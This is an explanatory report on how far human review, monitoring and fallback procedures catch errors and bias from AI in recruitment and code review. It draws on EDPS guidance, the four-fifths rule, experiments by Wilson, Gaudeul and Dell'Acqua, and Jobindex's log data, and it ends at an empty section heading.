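# Guardrails on AI in hiring and code review: what has been tested and why so little

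## What the guardrails are and what would show that they work

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants and to write software. Screening systems score or rank applicants from their CVs or recorded interviews, and coding systems write program changes that developers would otherwise make by hand. Both make mistakes. A screening system can put a suitable applicant at the bottom of the list, and faulty code can end up in a product that thousands of people use. Regulators and researchers therefore advise employers to adopt guardrails, which are workplace measures meant to prevent, catch or limit harm from the AI's output.

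An employer can have such measures and get no protection from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process does not ensure better results. Judging a guardrail requires knowing what it is supposed to do and what evidence would show that it works.

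### Review, monitoring and fallback

AI hiring systems differ in how much they leave to the recruiter. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), applicants record video answers, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. No human takes part in the scoring. Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex do much more. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they analyse the job advertisement, assess the AI's recommendations, add candidates from their own searches and have final responsibility for whom the company contacts.

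Developers on a team normally change their shared code by submitting a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. A colleague reviews the pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code, in a check called code review. In the running example, an AI system wrote the pull request, and a developer must approve it or send it back.

In both workplaces, review means checking a single AI output before it takes effect. A recruiter reads an applicant's file alongside the AI's score and decides whether to invite that person. A developer reads the changed lines of code and decides whether to merge them. A program can also review the output, as when a second AI system comments on the code. A reviewer overrides the AI by departing from its recommendation, for example by inviting the applicant it ranked 80th.

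Monitoring means measuring many outputs, during or after use, to find errors that single checks miss. Each rejection of a woman may look reasonable by itself, and only a count of a year's rejections will show that the system favours men. For code, a team can count failures after release and trace them to the pull requests that caused them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, for example 10 percent, and drawing both positive and negative outcomes. The negative outcomes matter a good deal in hiring because a recruiter who works down from the top of a ranked list may never open the file of someone the AI wrongly placed at the bottom.

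A fallback is a prepared way to undo an AI output or to do the work without the AI. For example, a rejected applicant can appeal and have a person read the application afresh, and a developer can revert a merged code change. Measures of this kind in the EDPS checklist include an appeal route, authority for operators to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal, and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support. These tests matter because a plan to return to manual screening is of little use if no one in the office can still do it well.

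Much of the literature groups these measures together as human oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for instance, uses the term both for watching a running system for failures or biased outcomes and for intervening in it, such as by overwriting a decision. It helps to test the measures separately, because a company can do one well and another badly.

### Four questions to ask of any guardrail

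The questions are ordered from easiest to hardest to answer. Documents show whether a guardrail exists, and activity logs show whether people use it. Testing whether it catches errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong. The final outcome may take months to appear.

| Question | Evidence in the recruiter's case | Evidence in the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist on paper? | A policy that lets her change the ranking | A rule that a person must approve each pull request |
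| Do people use it? | Files opened, time spent, overrides | Time spent, comments, pull requests sent back |
| Does it catch errors? | Share of wrongly ranked applicants whose placing she corrects | Share of faults that the reviewer finds before merging |
| Does it improve the final outcome? | Later job performance, fairness between groups, time to hire | Escaped defects: faults that pass review and surface after merging or release |

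Between 2014 and 2019, according to EDPS, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisors had the authority to override the classification, so an inspector who read only the rules would have found human oversight in place, but this guardrail hardly functioned in practice. Advisors had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

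People who use the guardrail may still miss the AI's errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own information contradicts it. A recruiter shows this bias if she sees ten years of relevant experience in a CV but rejects the applicant because the AI's score is low. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

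The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses this tendency by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to keep in mind that they may trust the results too readily or without thinking. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking. These questions are sensible, but answering yes to all of them would show only that the recruiter is in a position to correct the AI, not how often she does so correctly.

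A guardrail can be used regularly and still make decisions worse. Suppose an AI recommends either an interview or a rejection for each of 100 applicants and gets 10 of them wrong. Company policy requires a recruiter to confirm every recommendation, and the logs show that she opened all 100 files and overrode the AI 10 times. Only 1 of her overrides corrects an AI error, and the other 9 reverse recommendations that were right. The final list therefore contains 18 wrong decisions, 9 that she missed and 9 that she added, compared with 10 if she had not reviewed it. A manager might still find the number of overrides reassuring, because it matches the AI's error rate.

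The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as one of the performance indicators for oversight, but it is not very informative on its own. A rate near zero could mean an excellent AI or a recruiter who has stopped reading. The checklist pairs it with the error detection rate, which is much more informative and much harder to obtain. One way to measure that rate is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how often reviewers catch them. The EDPS recommends running such exercises regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as the exercises harm neither the operators' performance nor the people whose cases they handle.

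A guardrail can catch errors without improving outcomes. A recruiter may reinstate a strong applicant whom the hiring manager then turns down. A code reviewer may find many small faults and miss the one that brings the service down. EDPS similarly calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of the system's decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the outcomes are time to hire and the later job performance of the people hired, and the risk is that the system underestimates applicants' suitability. Wrongful rejection is especially difficult to measure because employers do not see how the people they rejected later perform at work.

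### Measuring fairness with the impact ratio

Fairness between groups needs a number of its own, and the usual one in the United States is the impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose that an employer selects 22 percent of the women who apply and 30 percent of the men. The impact ratio for women is

0.22 / 0.30 ≈ 0.73.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under it, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). A ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold. If the employer selects 30 percent of the men, it would have to select at least 24 percent of the women to meet it.

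Under the same text, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. The ratio in the example is 0.73 whether there are 100 or 1,000 each of women and men. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 percentage points or more about one time in five with the smaller groups, but less than once in 10,000 with the larger ones. In 2023 guidance summarised in Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the EEOC also cautioned that it might not accept compliance with the rule as sufficient proof that a selection procedure is lawful.

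The rule's legal standing is in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC submitted a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). Existing obligations generally remain until such a rule is published and takes effect, and Title VII would stay in force afterwards. The guidelines' ratio is useful regardless, and New York City's bias-audit law also relies on it.

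To judge a guardrail, it helps to calculate the ratio twice, once for the AI's shortlist and once for the list after the recruiter's changes. If both ratios are 0.73, her review hasn't changed the disparity. If the ratio rises, she has narrowed the gap, but the ratio doesn't measure whether she picked suitable people, since selecting at random from enough applicants would also give a ratio close to 1.

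### Trials of the AI and trials of the guardrail

Most large experiments in this area vary whether people use AI, or which AI they use, and leave the guardrail unchanged. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, which EDPS describes. Some participants received no recommendations, and the rest received them from one of two systems, only one of which was designed to mitigate bias. The investigators found no tendency among participants to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites an earlier study that varied the quality of the AI that recruiters received. Neither study compared different ways of reviewing the AI's output.

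Suppose a software company compares teams with and without a coding AI, all under the usual code review, and counts 7 escaped defects per 100 pull requests with the AI and 10 without. Perhaps the AI writes cleaner code and the reviewers catch nothing, or perhaps it writes worse code and the reviewers catch most of the faults. Either explanation fits the numbers, but the company could do without the review only if the first is true.

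A trial can isolate a guardrail's effect by keeping the AI the same and varying the review, monitoring or fallback around it. For example, two groups of recruiters could receive identical rankings from the same system, with one group seeing the score at once and the other recording its own judgement first. Any difference in errors caught would then come from the order of work, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups. A 2021 medical experiment, summarised by EDPS, is a partial precedent. In it, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written patient cases, some of which came with AI recommendations and various forms of explanation. Accuracy dropped significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The comparisons that varied only the explanation tested an aid to review, and the result gives reason to doubt that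 explanations reliably help reviewers find mistakes.

Even when the AI stays the same, a comparison can mislead if people choose for themselves who gets the guardrail. Suppose team leaders at a company request a second reviewer mainly for complicated pull requests, which contain more faults to begin with. If those pull requests have 6 escaped defects per 100, against 3 per 100 for the rest, the second reviewer will look harmful. If instead the most careful teams volunteer for extra review, the review will look more effective than it is.

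Random assignment removes this problem. The company chooses at random which pull requests get a second reviewer. The two groups then have roughly the same proportion of complicated changes, and they are also similar in everything else that affects defects, including things nobody recorded. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the number of pull requests grows, and statistical tests can estimate how large they are likely to be.

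Comparing the months before and after a new guardrail is cheaper than a randomised trial but gives weaker evidence, because the AI, the workload or the mix of applicants may have changed in the meantime. An update to the AI can also alter the guardrail's effect. The EDPS checklist calls for reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because new system logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete. A randomised trial compares groups over the same period, so an update reaches both, but its result still comes from the version of the AI that reviewers were checking at the time.

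## Experiments on whether people correct bad hiring recommendations

In everyday recruitment, nobody knows for certain which of an AI's recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can know if they set the AI's bias themselves or have a separate measure of each applicant's ability. Of three such experiments, two used an AI that favoured applicants of a certain race, gender or nationality, and the third used one that misjudged a known share of applicants. All three mainly tested the AI, although one also included a small test of a guardrail.

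### Recommendations that favour one group

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 US adults through the online research platform Prolific and had usable data from 528. Each participant completed four screening scenarios, reading a job description and five CVs in each, with four minutes to pick three people for interview. Four of the CVs belonged to qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled race. The fifth man was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

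Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to fill three places from two White applicants and two others, and so chose both applicants from one group and only one from the other. The investigators measured how often the group with two places was White.

The first scenario came without recommendations. The other three came in random order with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral (one applicant from each group), moderately biased or severely biased (both from the same group). To set the moderate rates, the investigators ran CVs through three language models and counted how often White applicants reached the top tenth. Other participants saw the reverse bias at the same rates. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the estimates were:

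| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, human review removed essentially none of the bias. When it was severely biased, participants disagreed with the AI about one time in ten for high-status jobs and one time in seven for low-status ones. A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones.

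These numbers come from 1,526 of the original 2,300 scenarios. Some scenarios were excluded because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first wave of participants. Another 345, or 15 percent of the original total, were excluded because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant. Excluding those 345 is reasonable for estimating racial preference, but it also removes some of the least attentive reviewing from the results.

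A more important limit for employers is that the applicants for each job had work histories of similar quality. The AI's recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and following it didn't mean choosing someone less suitable. Each participant also saw only one scenario with severe bias, and nobody could have recognised the bias from that case alone, because two White recommendations out of four qualified applicants could easily be a coincidence. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a biased AI's preferences pass through case-by-case review, but it provides little evidence about whether people would accept an applicant who is obviously worse.

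The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals who had been warned of the bias would do better, in the experiment with HR and lending staff described earlier (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In it, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave each person no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the people who received it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them the grade it gave for each characteristic.

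The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and decided how much of a small loan to repay. HR professionals tried to hire people who would complete many sums, and bank professionals tried to lend to people who would repay. Both groups earned more if they chose well.

The earlier finding that participants showed no preference for the fair AI's advice combines both sectors. Participants followed neither AI very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had ignored the AI. Because both systems had so little influence, a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

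Without AI, participants as a whole favoured women and Germans. The discriminatory "generic" AI still pushed their choices towards men and further against Italians, while the fair AI reduced the gender gap. The size of the generic AI's effect on gender is less clear because two accounts of the experiment describe it differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the outcome as discrimination against women. The detailed results in the longer report describe a smaller gender gap overall, with male participants switching to favouring men.

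In the hiring half, which had 706 participants, the people HR professionals chose without AI completed 59.1 sums on average. The average for all applicants was 61, so the professionals did no better than chance. With either AI, their choices averaged 59.9 sums. Following the recommendations would have raised the average to 61.2 with the fair AI and 64.8 with the generic one. The HR professionals reported relying on the AI more than the bankers did, and rated it fairer and more accurate.

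In the lending half, with 705 participants, chosen borrowers repaid 109.1 points without AI, 107.2 with the fair AI and 109.8 with the generic AI. Following the recommendations would have raised repayment to 114.9 with the fair AI and 119.8 with the generic AI. The bankers did not favour either gender or nationality when they decided alone, which suggests that the original preference for women and Germans came mostly from the HR half. In both sectors, participants rated the discriminatory AI just as fair as the fair AI, despite the warning.

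In both sectors, the generic AI was also the more profitable one to follow, so participants who suspected that it discriminated still had a financial reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced recruiter discriminate more precisely. Suppose a recruiter hires a man unless the woman is better by at least 2 points. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. Working alone, the recruiter may misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. An accurate AI would report the true gap of 1 point, and the recruiter would hire the man. They found no sign of this effect in the experiment. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices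 about equally whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI.

### Less attention when the AI is better

An AI can also make errors that don't favour any group. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that making such an AI more accurate may not improve hiring decisions, because a recruiter who trusts the AI has less reason to read the applicant's file.

The argument rests on a simple model. An applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, and p is the probability of suitability before anyone looks at the application. The AI produces a score s between 0 and 1. Among suitable applicants the scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), and among unsuitable ones a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a stands for the AI's precision. At a = 1 both groups' scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and tell the recruiter nothing. As a grows, suitable applicants cluster near 1 and unsuitable ones near 0. By Bayes'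 rule, the probability that an applicant with score s is suitable is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter receives 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Examining the file carefully reduces her payoff by C, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Under the model's assumptions, a careful examination always leads to the correct decision, so it leaves her with 1 − C. If she acts on the score alone, she is right with probability P when she invites the applicant and 1 − P when she rejects them. Examining the file is worth the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so fewer files fall inside that range.

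This can lower the joint result. Suppose, for example, that half the applicants are suitable and C is 0.1, so the recruiter examines a file unless she is already 90 percent sure.

- With a = 2, the AI on its own is right about 75 percent of applicants. The recruiter examines 80 percent of the files, and together they get 99.0 percent right.
- With a = 3, the AI on its own is right about 87.5 percent. She examines only 41 percent of the files, and together they get 98.4 percent right.

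The better AI makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter leaves more of them unexamined. If the AI improves much further, the joint accuracy of the recruiter and the AI rises again because hardly any mistakes remain. The recruiter's behavior is reasonable, since the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses, but the employer ends up with the extra wrong decisions.

The outcome depends on how much effort careful reading takes. If C is 0.3, she examines far fewer files even before the AI improves, and the same improvement raises joint accuracy from 91.0 to 93.8 percent. So the model shows that better AI can make the joint decision worse, but not how often this happens.

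Dell'Acqua tested the prediction with 181 professional recruiters, hired from a freelance platform at their usual rates (about $40 an hour on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested the respondents' mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the correct answer for every applicant.

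Random assignment gave recruiters no AI, an AI with about 75 percent accuracy, one with about 85 percent, or a practically perfect one. They knew which they had. Everyone judged 4 applications without AI, followed by 8 under their assigned condition, and received feedback on all 12. The main results cover the remaining 32 applications, without feedback, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Adding the estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI gives these figures:

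| AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy score, weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Practically perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not open significantly more sections of the application, so they presumably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

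There is much less evidence that the weaker AI produced better decisions, and not enough to justify buying a worse AI. The difference in confidence-weighted scores is borderline (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The difference in the share of correct decisions is 1 percentage point (p of about 0.5), which would be unsurprising if the two systems were equally helpful.

The figures also fit the phrase "falling asleep" less well than the title suggests. A recruiter who copied the better AI without reading anything would have been right about 85 percent of the time, but the recruiters who had it were right 74 percent of the time. They can only have lost that accuracy by overriding correct recommendations. They followed the AI in about 74 percent of cases and spent no longer on each application than recruiters without AI, so hasty overrides seem to be a large part of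 the problem.

Dell'Acqua reaches a different conclusion, estimating that the better AI made recruiters less accurate by leading them to follow it more often. That estimate is only weakly significant. Dell'Acqua also assumes that the AI's quality affects accuracy only through how often recruiters follow it, but the better AI also gives better advice.

In the model, careful reading always leads to the right answer, a simplification that Dell'Acqua acknowledges. But in the experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Greater effort helps only if the reviewer can see something in the file that the AI has missed or misread, and in this task there may have been few such errors to find. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have done better to follow the recommendations of the AI that was 85 percent accurate without review.

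Recruiters who reported considerable HR experience gained about 3 percentage points from the weaker AI, and the others gained almost nothing, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

### Changing how people review

In the comparisons so far, everyone who had an AI followed the same review procedure, with one exception. In a secondary part of their experiment, Wilson and colleagues randomised whether participants took an implicit association test before or after screening. In this test, people press keys to sort words and pictures as quickly as they can. If they sort faster when a racial group shares a key with high status, for example, that counts as a sign that they unconsciously associate the two. Some employers already use such tests in bias training.

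This is a trial of a guardrail because the two groups differed only in how the reviewer was prepared. It is a small trial, since the preparation took about five minutes and the investigators measured its effect in the same session. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

When the test came first, preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs rose by 13.0 and 12.7 percent, respectively, and preference for Asian applicants for low-status jobs fell by 12.6 percent. All three changes go against the common association of White people with high status. The paper does not define the percentages, but they compare predicted probabilities, so they are probably percentage points. If so, a 13 percent rise would take a selection rate from 40 percent to 53 percent, rather than to about 45 percent.

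The overall pattern, in which task order changed how job status affected choices, is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons is. The true effect for any one group could therefore be much smaller than 13 points, or zero.

The result supports the test as a way to change whom people choose, but does not show that it helps them correct the AI. The test targets reviewers' own stereotypes, and a shift away from those does not always counteract the AI's bias. If the AI favours White applicants for a management job, choosing more Black applicants counteracts its bias, but if the AI favours Black applicants, the same shift adds to it. Wilson and colleagues report no significant effect in which the benefit of the test depended on what the AI recommended.

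Explanations and warnings are the other obvious guardrails to try, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment included both. Every participant with an AI saw how it had graded each characteristic, and everyone with the generic AI received the warning about discrimination. Because no group used the same AI without them, the experiment can't separate their effect from the AI's. They may have prevented some discrimination, but participants still followed the generic AI at least as much as the fair one.

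Warnings could work if they help people notice bias in the case they are judging. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 participants assessed German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI when they noticed it was biased. But people who notice bias may be more careful to begin with, so this does not show that pointing it out would have the same effect on everyone else. The research on explanations that Wilson and colleagues review is mixed, and the benefit often depends on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

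None of the three experiments tested the effect of having recruiters judge an applicant before seeing the AI's advice, or of making them justify their decisions to someone else. Employers could easily introduce either practice, but these experiments give them no basis for predicting how it would affect hiring.

### What carries over to real recruitment

Lay participants are unlikely to fully explain the poor results, although the most common criticism of such experiments is that the participants are not recruiters. Wilson and colleagues recruited members of the public, many of whom had some experience of hiring or managing people. Hiring experience made no detectable difference to how they responded to the AI. The other two experiments used professionals, and neither found that professional review reliably improved on the AI.

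Time pressure doesn't explain these results either. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes for five CVs, which sounds rushed but was chosen to resemble real screening. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a paid hour for 44 applications, more than 80 seconds for each, and those without AI used about 20 seconds. A company cannot assume that recruiters given more time per applicant will spend it reading.

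The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Wilson and colleagues paid participants a flat $8.65, and the HR professionals in the European experiment earned about €6 on average. No participant had to work with the person they picked or defend a rejection in court. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful, or more reluctant to depart from the AI, as happened with the Polish client advisors whose managers feared scrutiny of overrides. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger in a given company.

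The task matters more than any of this, because it determines whether the reviewer has anything to contribute. The HR professionals in the European experiment had to use details such as age, income and nationality to guess who was quick at adding numbers. Their professional knowledge was of almost no use, and they performed poorly. A recruiter who knows that a certain employer's "senior analyst" is a junior role has information that the AI may lack. Where such knowledge is common, the experiments underestimate how much human review helps, and the study of working recruiters at Jobindex is a better place to look for that benefit.

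The AI systems were also simpler than those companies buy. Wilson and colleagues simulated theirs. A real system that recommended only White applicants for every high-status job would probably be noticed within weeks, so their moderate condition is more realistic. In that condition, participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly. The other two experiments used working prediction models, but these were small and built for research. None of the three experiments had the AI write a persuasive summary of each applicant, as current language models can. Such a summary could make a bad recommendation easier or harder to spot.

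### Records that would reveal the same failure in a company

A company can look for these failures in its own data if it stores the AI's recommendation separately from the recruiter's decision. The most informative comparison is between how often the recruiter overrides the AI when it is wrong and how often she does so when it is right. Suppose experienced colleagues reassess 200 randomly chosen applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the recruiter's decision, and conclude that the AI was wrong about 30 applicants and right about 170. If the recruiter overrode the AI in 3 of the 30 cases and 17 of the 170, her override rate is 10 percent in both groups, and she is not telling good recommendations from bad ones.

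Most of an effective reviewer's overrides would be among the 30 wrong recommendations. With so few of these, the estimate is rough, since 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. A larger sample narrows this range, and seeded errors can supply more cases. The colleagues' verdicts can also be wrong, so it helps to have two colleagues judge each file independently and to examine any disagreements.

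Comparing impact ratios before and after review will show whether the recruiter is passing on the AI's disparity, as participants did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Participants in the European experiment departed from the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so a company should also count overrides by group to check whether its recruiters mostly reinstate applicants of one gender or nationality. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of that experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases.

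The time recruiters spend reading each application is worth recording before and after an AI update. If the median falls from 30 seconds to 19 after the company announces a more accurate system, its recruiters are behaving like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment. That is a reason to recheck a sample of their decisions, but it doesn't prove that the decisions have become worse.

Asking recruiters how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for these records. Gaudeul and colleagues asked their participants this and found no significant relation between the answers and how often people had followed the recommendations.

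## Human review in real recruitment

Jobindex, the Danish job portal, already keeps most of these records. It logs which candidates its AI recommends for each job and which ones the recruiter looks at and contacts. Mesut Kaya of Jobindex and Toine Bogers of the IT University of Copenhagen analysed these logs in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, which covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025.

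For each job, the recruiter first sees a list of 100 candidates the AI picked from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. She can work through the list or skip it, and either way she can search the database herself with keywords and filters. On average she contacts 23 people. Recruiters used the AI's list in 37,070 jobs and skipped it in 21,695.

### Gender balance with and without the AI

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio much like the impact ratio:

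(contacts with women / women's CVs online) / (contacts with men / men's CVs online).

If recruiters make 1,000 contacts per 10,000 women's CVs in a month and 1,250 per 10,000 men's CVs, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity. The women's rate is always the numerator, so the ratio is above 1 when women are contacted at a higher rate than men.

If Jobindex had contacted the AI's top candidates automatically, without any recruiter, the ratio would have been 0.699. With recruiters, the averages over the 27 months were:

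| Candidates | Summary seen | CV opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter skipped the AI's list | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Recruiter used the AI's list | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| – candidates from the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| – candidates from her own later search | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

In every row the ratio rises as the recruiter gets closer to a decision. The figures imply that only about a quarter of the people contacted in the second row came from the AI's list, since 0.854 is about a quarter of the way from 0.876 to 0.791.

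Kaya and Bogers conclude that human oversight can reduce the AI's bias and that recruiter and AI together are "more than the sum" of their parts. The advantage of using the list over skipping it is 0.041, which they report as statistically significant. (Their text gives it as 0.063, which is actually the gap between 0.876 and 0.813.)

### Did the recruiters reduce the bias?

There is fairly good evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's list. In the jobs where they used it, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Both numbers come from the same jobs, so differences in job type can't explain the gap.

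It is less clear why this happened, because Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may want a diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but recruiters would then have had to guess gender from other details. Another explanation, which doesn't require guessing, is that the AI underrates women. It learned from candidates' responses to earlier contacts, and Kaya and Bogers think it may have absorbed a bias from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. A woman would then need a stronger CV than a man to get onto the list, and a recruiter who simply picked the strongest CVs would pick more women. Employers whose recruiters see names can't count on the same correction.

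There is much weaker evidence that using the AI's list made recruiters fairer than they would have been without it. Recruiters chose whether to use the list for each job, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it looked, and both could affect how many suitable women the database contains.

The published averages allow a rough check. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.699 across all jobs and 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list, which puts the skipped jobs at about 0.68. So the AI's own picks were already closer to parity in the jobs where recruiters went on to use them. Comparing the people contacted with the AI's picks for the same kind of job gives

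- list used: 0.854 / 0.710 ≈ 1.20
- list skipped: 0.813 / 0.68 ≈ 1.20.

By this estimate, the recruiters' ratio was about 20 percent above the AI's whether or not they used its list. The mix of jobs could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent benefit of combining recruiter and AI.

The high ratio for later searches, 0.876, is also inconclusive. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improves the recruiter's own search, but the list may simply change which candidates are left to find. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women have CVs online and that a job suits 12 men and 8 women. A recruiter who searches alone contacts all 20, for a ratio of 0.67. With the AI, she finds 8 of the men and 4 of the women on the list and the other 4 men and 4 women through her own search. The ratio is now 0.5 for the list and 1 for her own search, although she has contacted the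 same 20 people.

Gender balance also improved over time in the jobs where recruiters used the list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top candidates also moved towards gender parity over the same months, even though Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers attribute that shift to a change in whose CVs were in the database, which could also explain the recruiters' improvement.

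The overall averages don't show the large differences between occupations. In 74 of 87 job categories, women were underrepresented among the people contacted relative to their presence in the category. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women have 64 percent of the CVs, but 1.39 for executive managers and board members. Individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in gender balance between jobs, so Jobindex has little reason to single out particular recruiters for training.

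Jobindex doesn't know whom its client companies hired, but it does know how candidates responded when recruiters contacted them. About 15 percent responded positively, 14 percent responded negatively, and the rest didn't respond. Jobs with a more even gender balance had a very slightly higher share of positive responses (a correlation of 0.067), so there is no sign that balance reduced candidates' interest. These data can't show whether the candidates were any good at the job.

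### Why the laboratory results look worse

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly, whereas recruiters at Jobindex moved well away from their AI's. The results differ partly because the studies compare different things. The Jobindex figures show how far recruiters moved from the AI's list, and the experiments show how far an AI moves people from what they would have chosen without it. Both can happen in the same decision. Suppose a recruiter working alone would produce a shortlist with a ratio of 0.9, the AI's list has a ratio of 0.7, and her shortlist after using it has a ratio of 0.8. She has removed a third of the AI's disparity, but her shortlist is still less balanced than it would have been without the AI.

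Recruiters at Jobindex also had a different task from the laboratory participants. Wilson and colleagues' participants were choosing between similarly qualified applicants and had little reason to resist the AI's suggestion. A Jobindex recruiter contacts about 23 people and can add a promising candidate without dropping anyone. Recruiters can also search the whole database, where they found most of the people they contacted. The laboratory participants saw names that signalled race, and those in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew each applicant's gender and nationality, so their own preferences could affect their choices. It would be risky to apply the Jobindex result to a company where the recruiter sees only the applicants that the AI has passed.

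### Managers who overrule a hiring test

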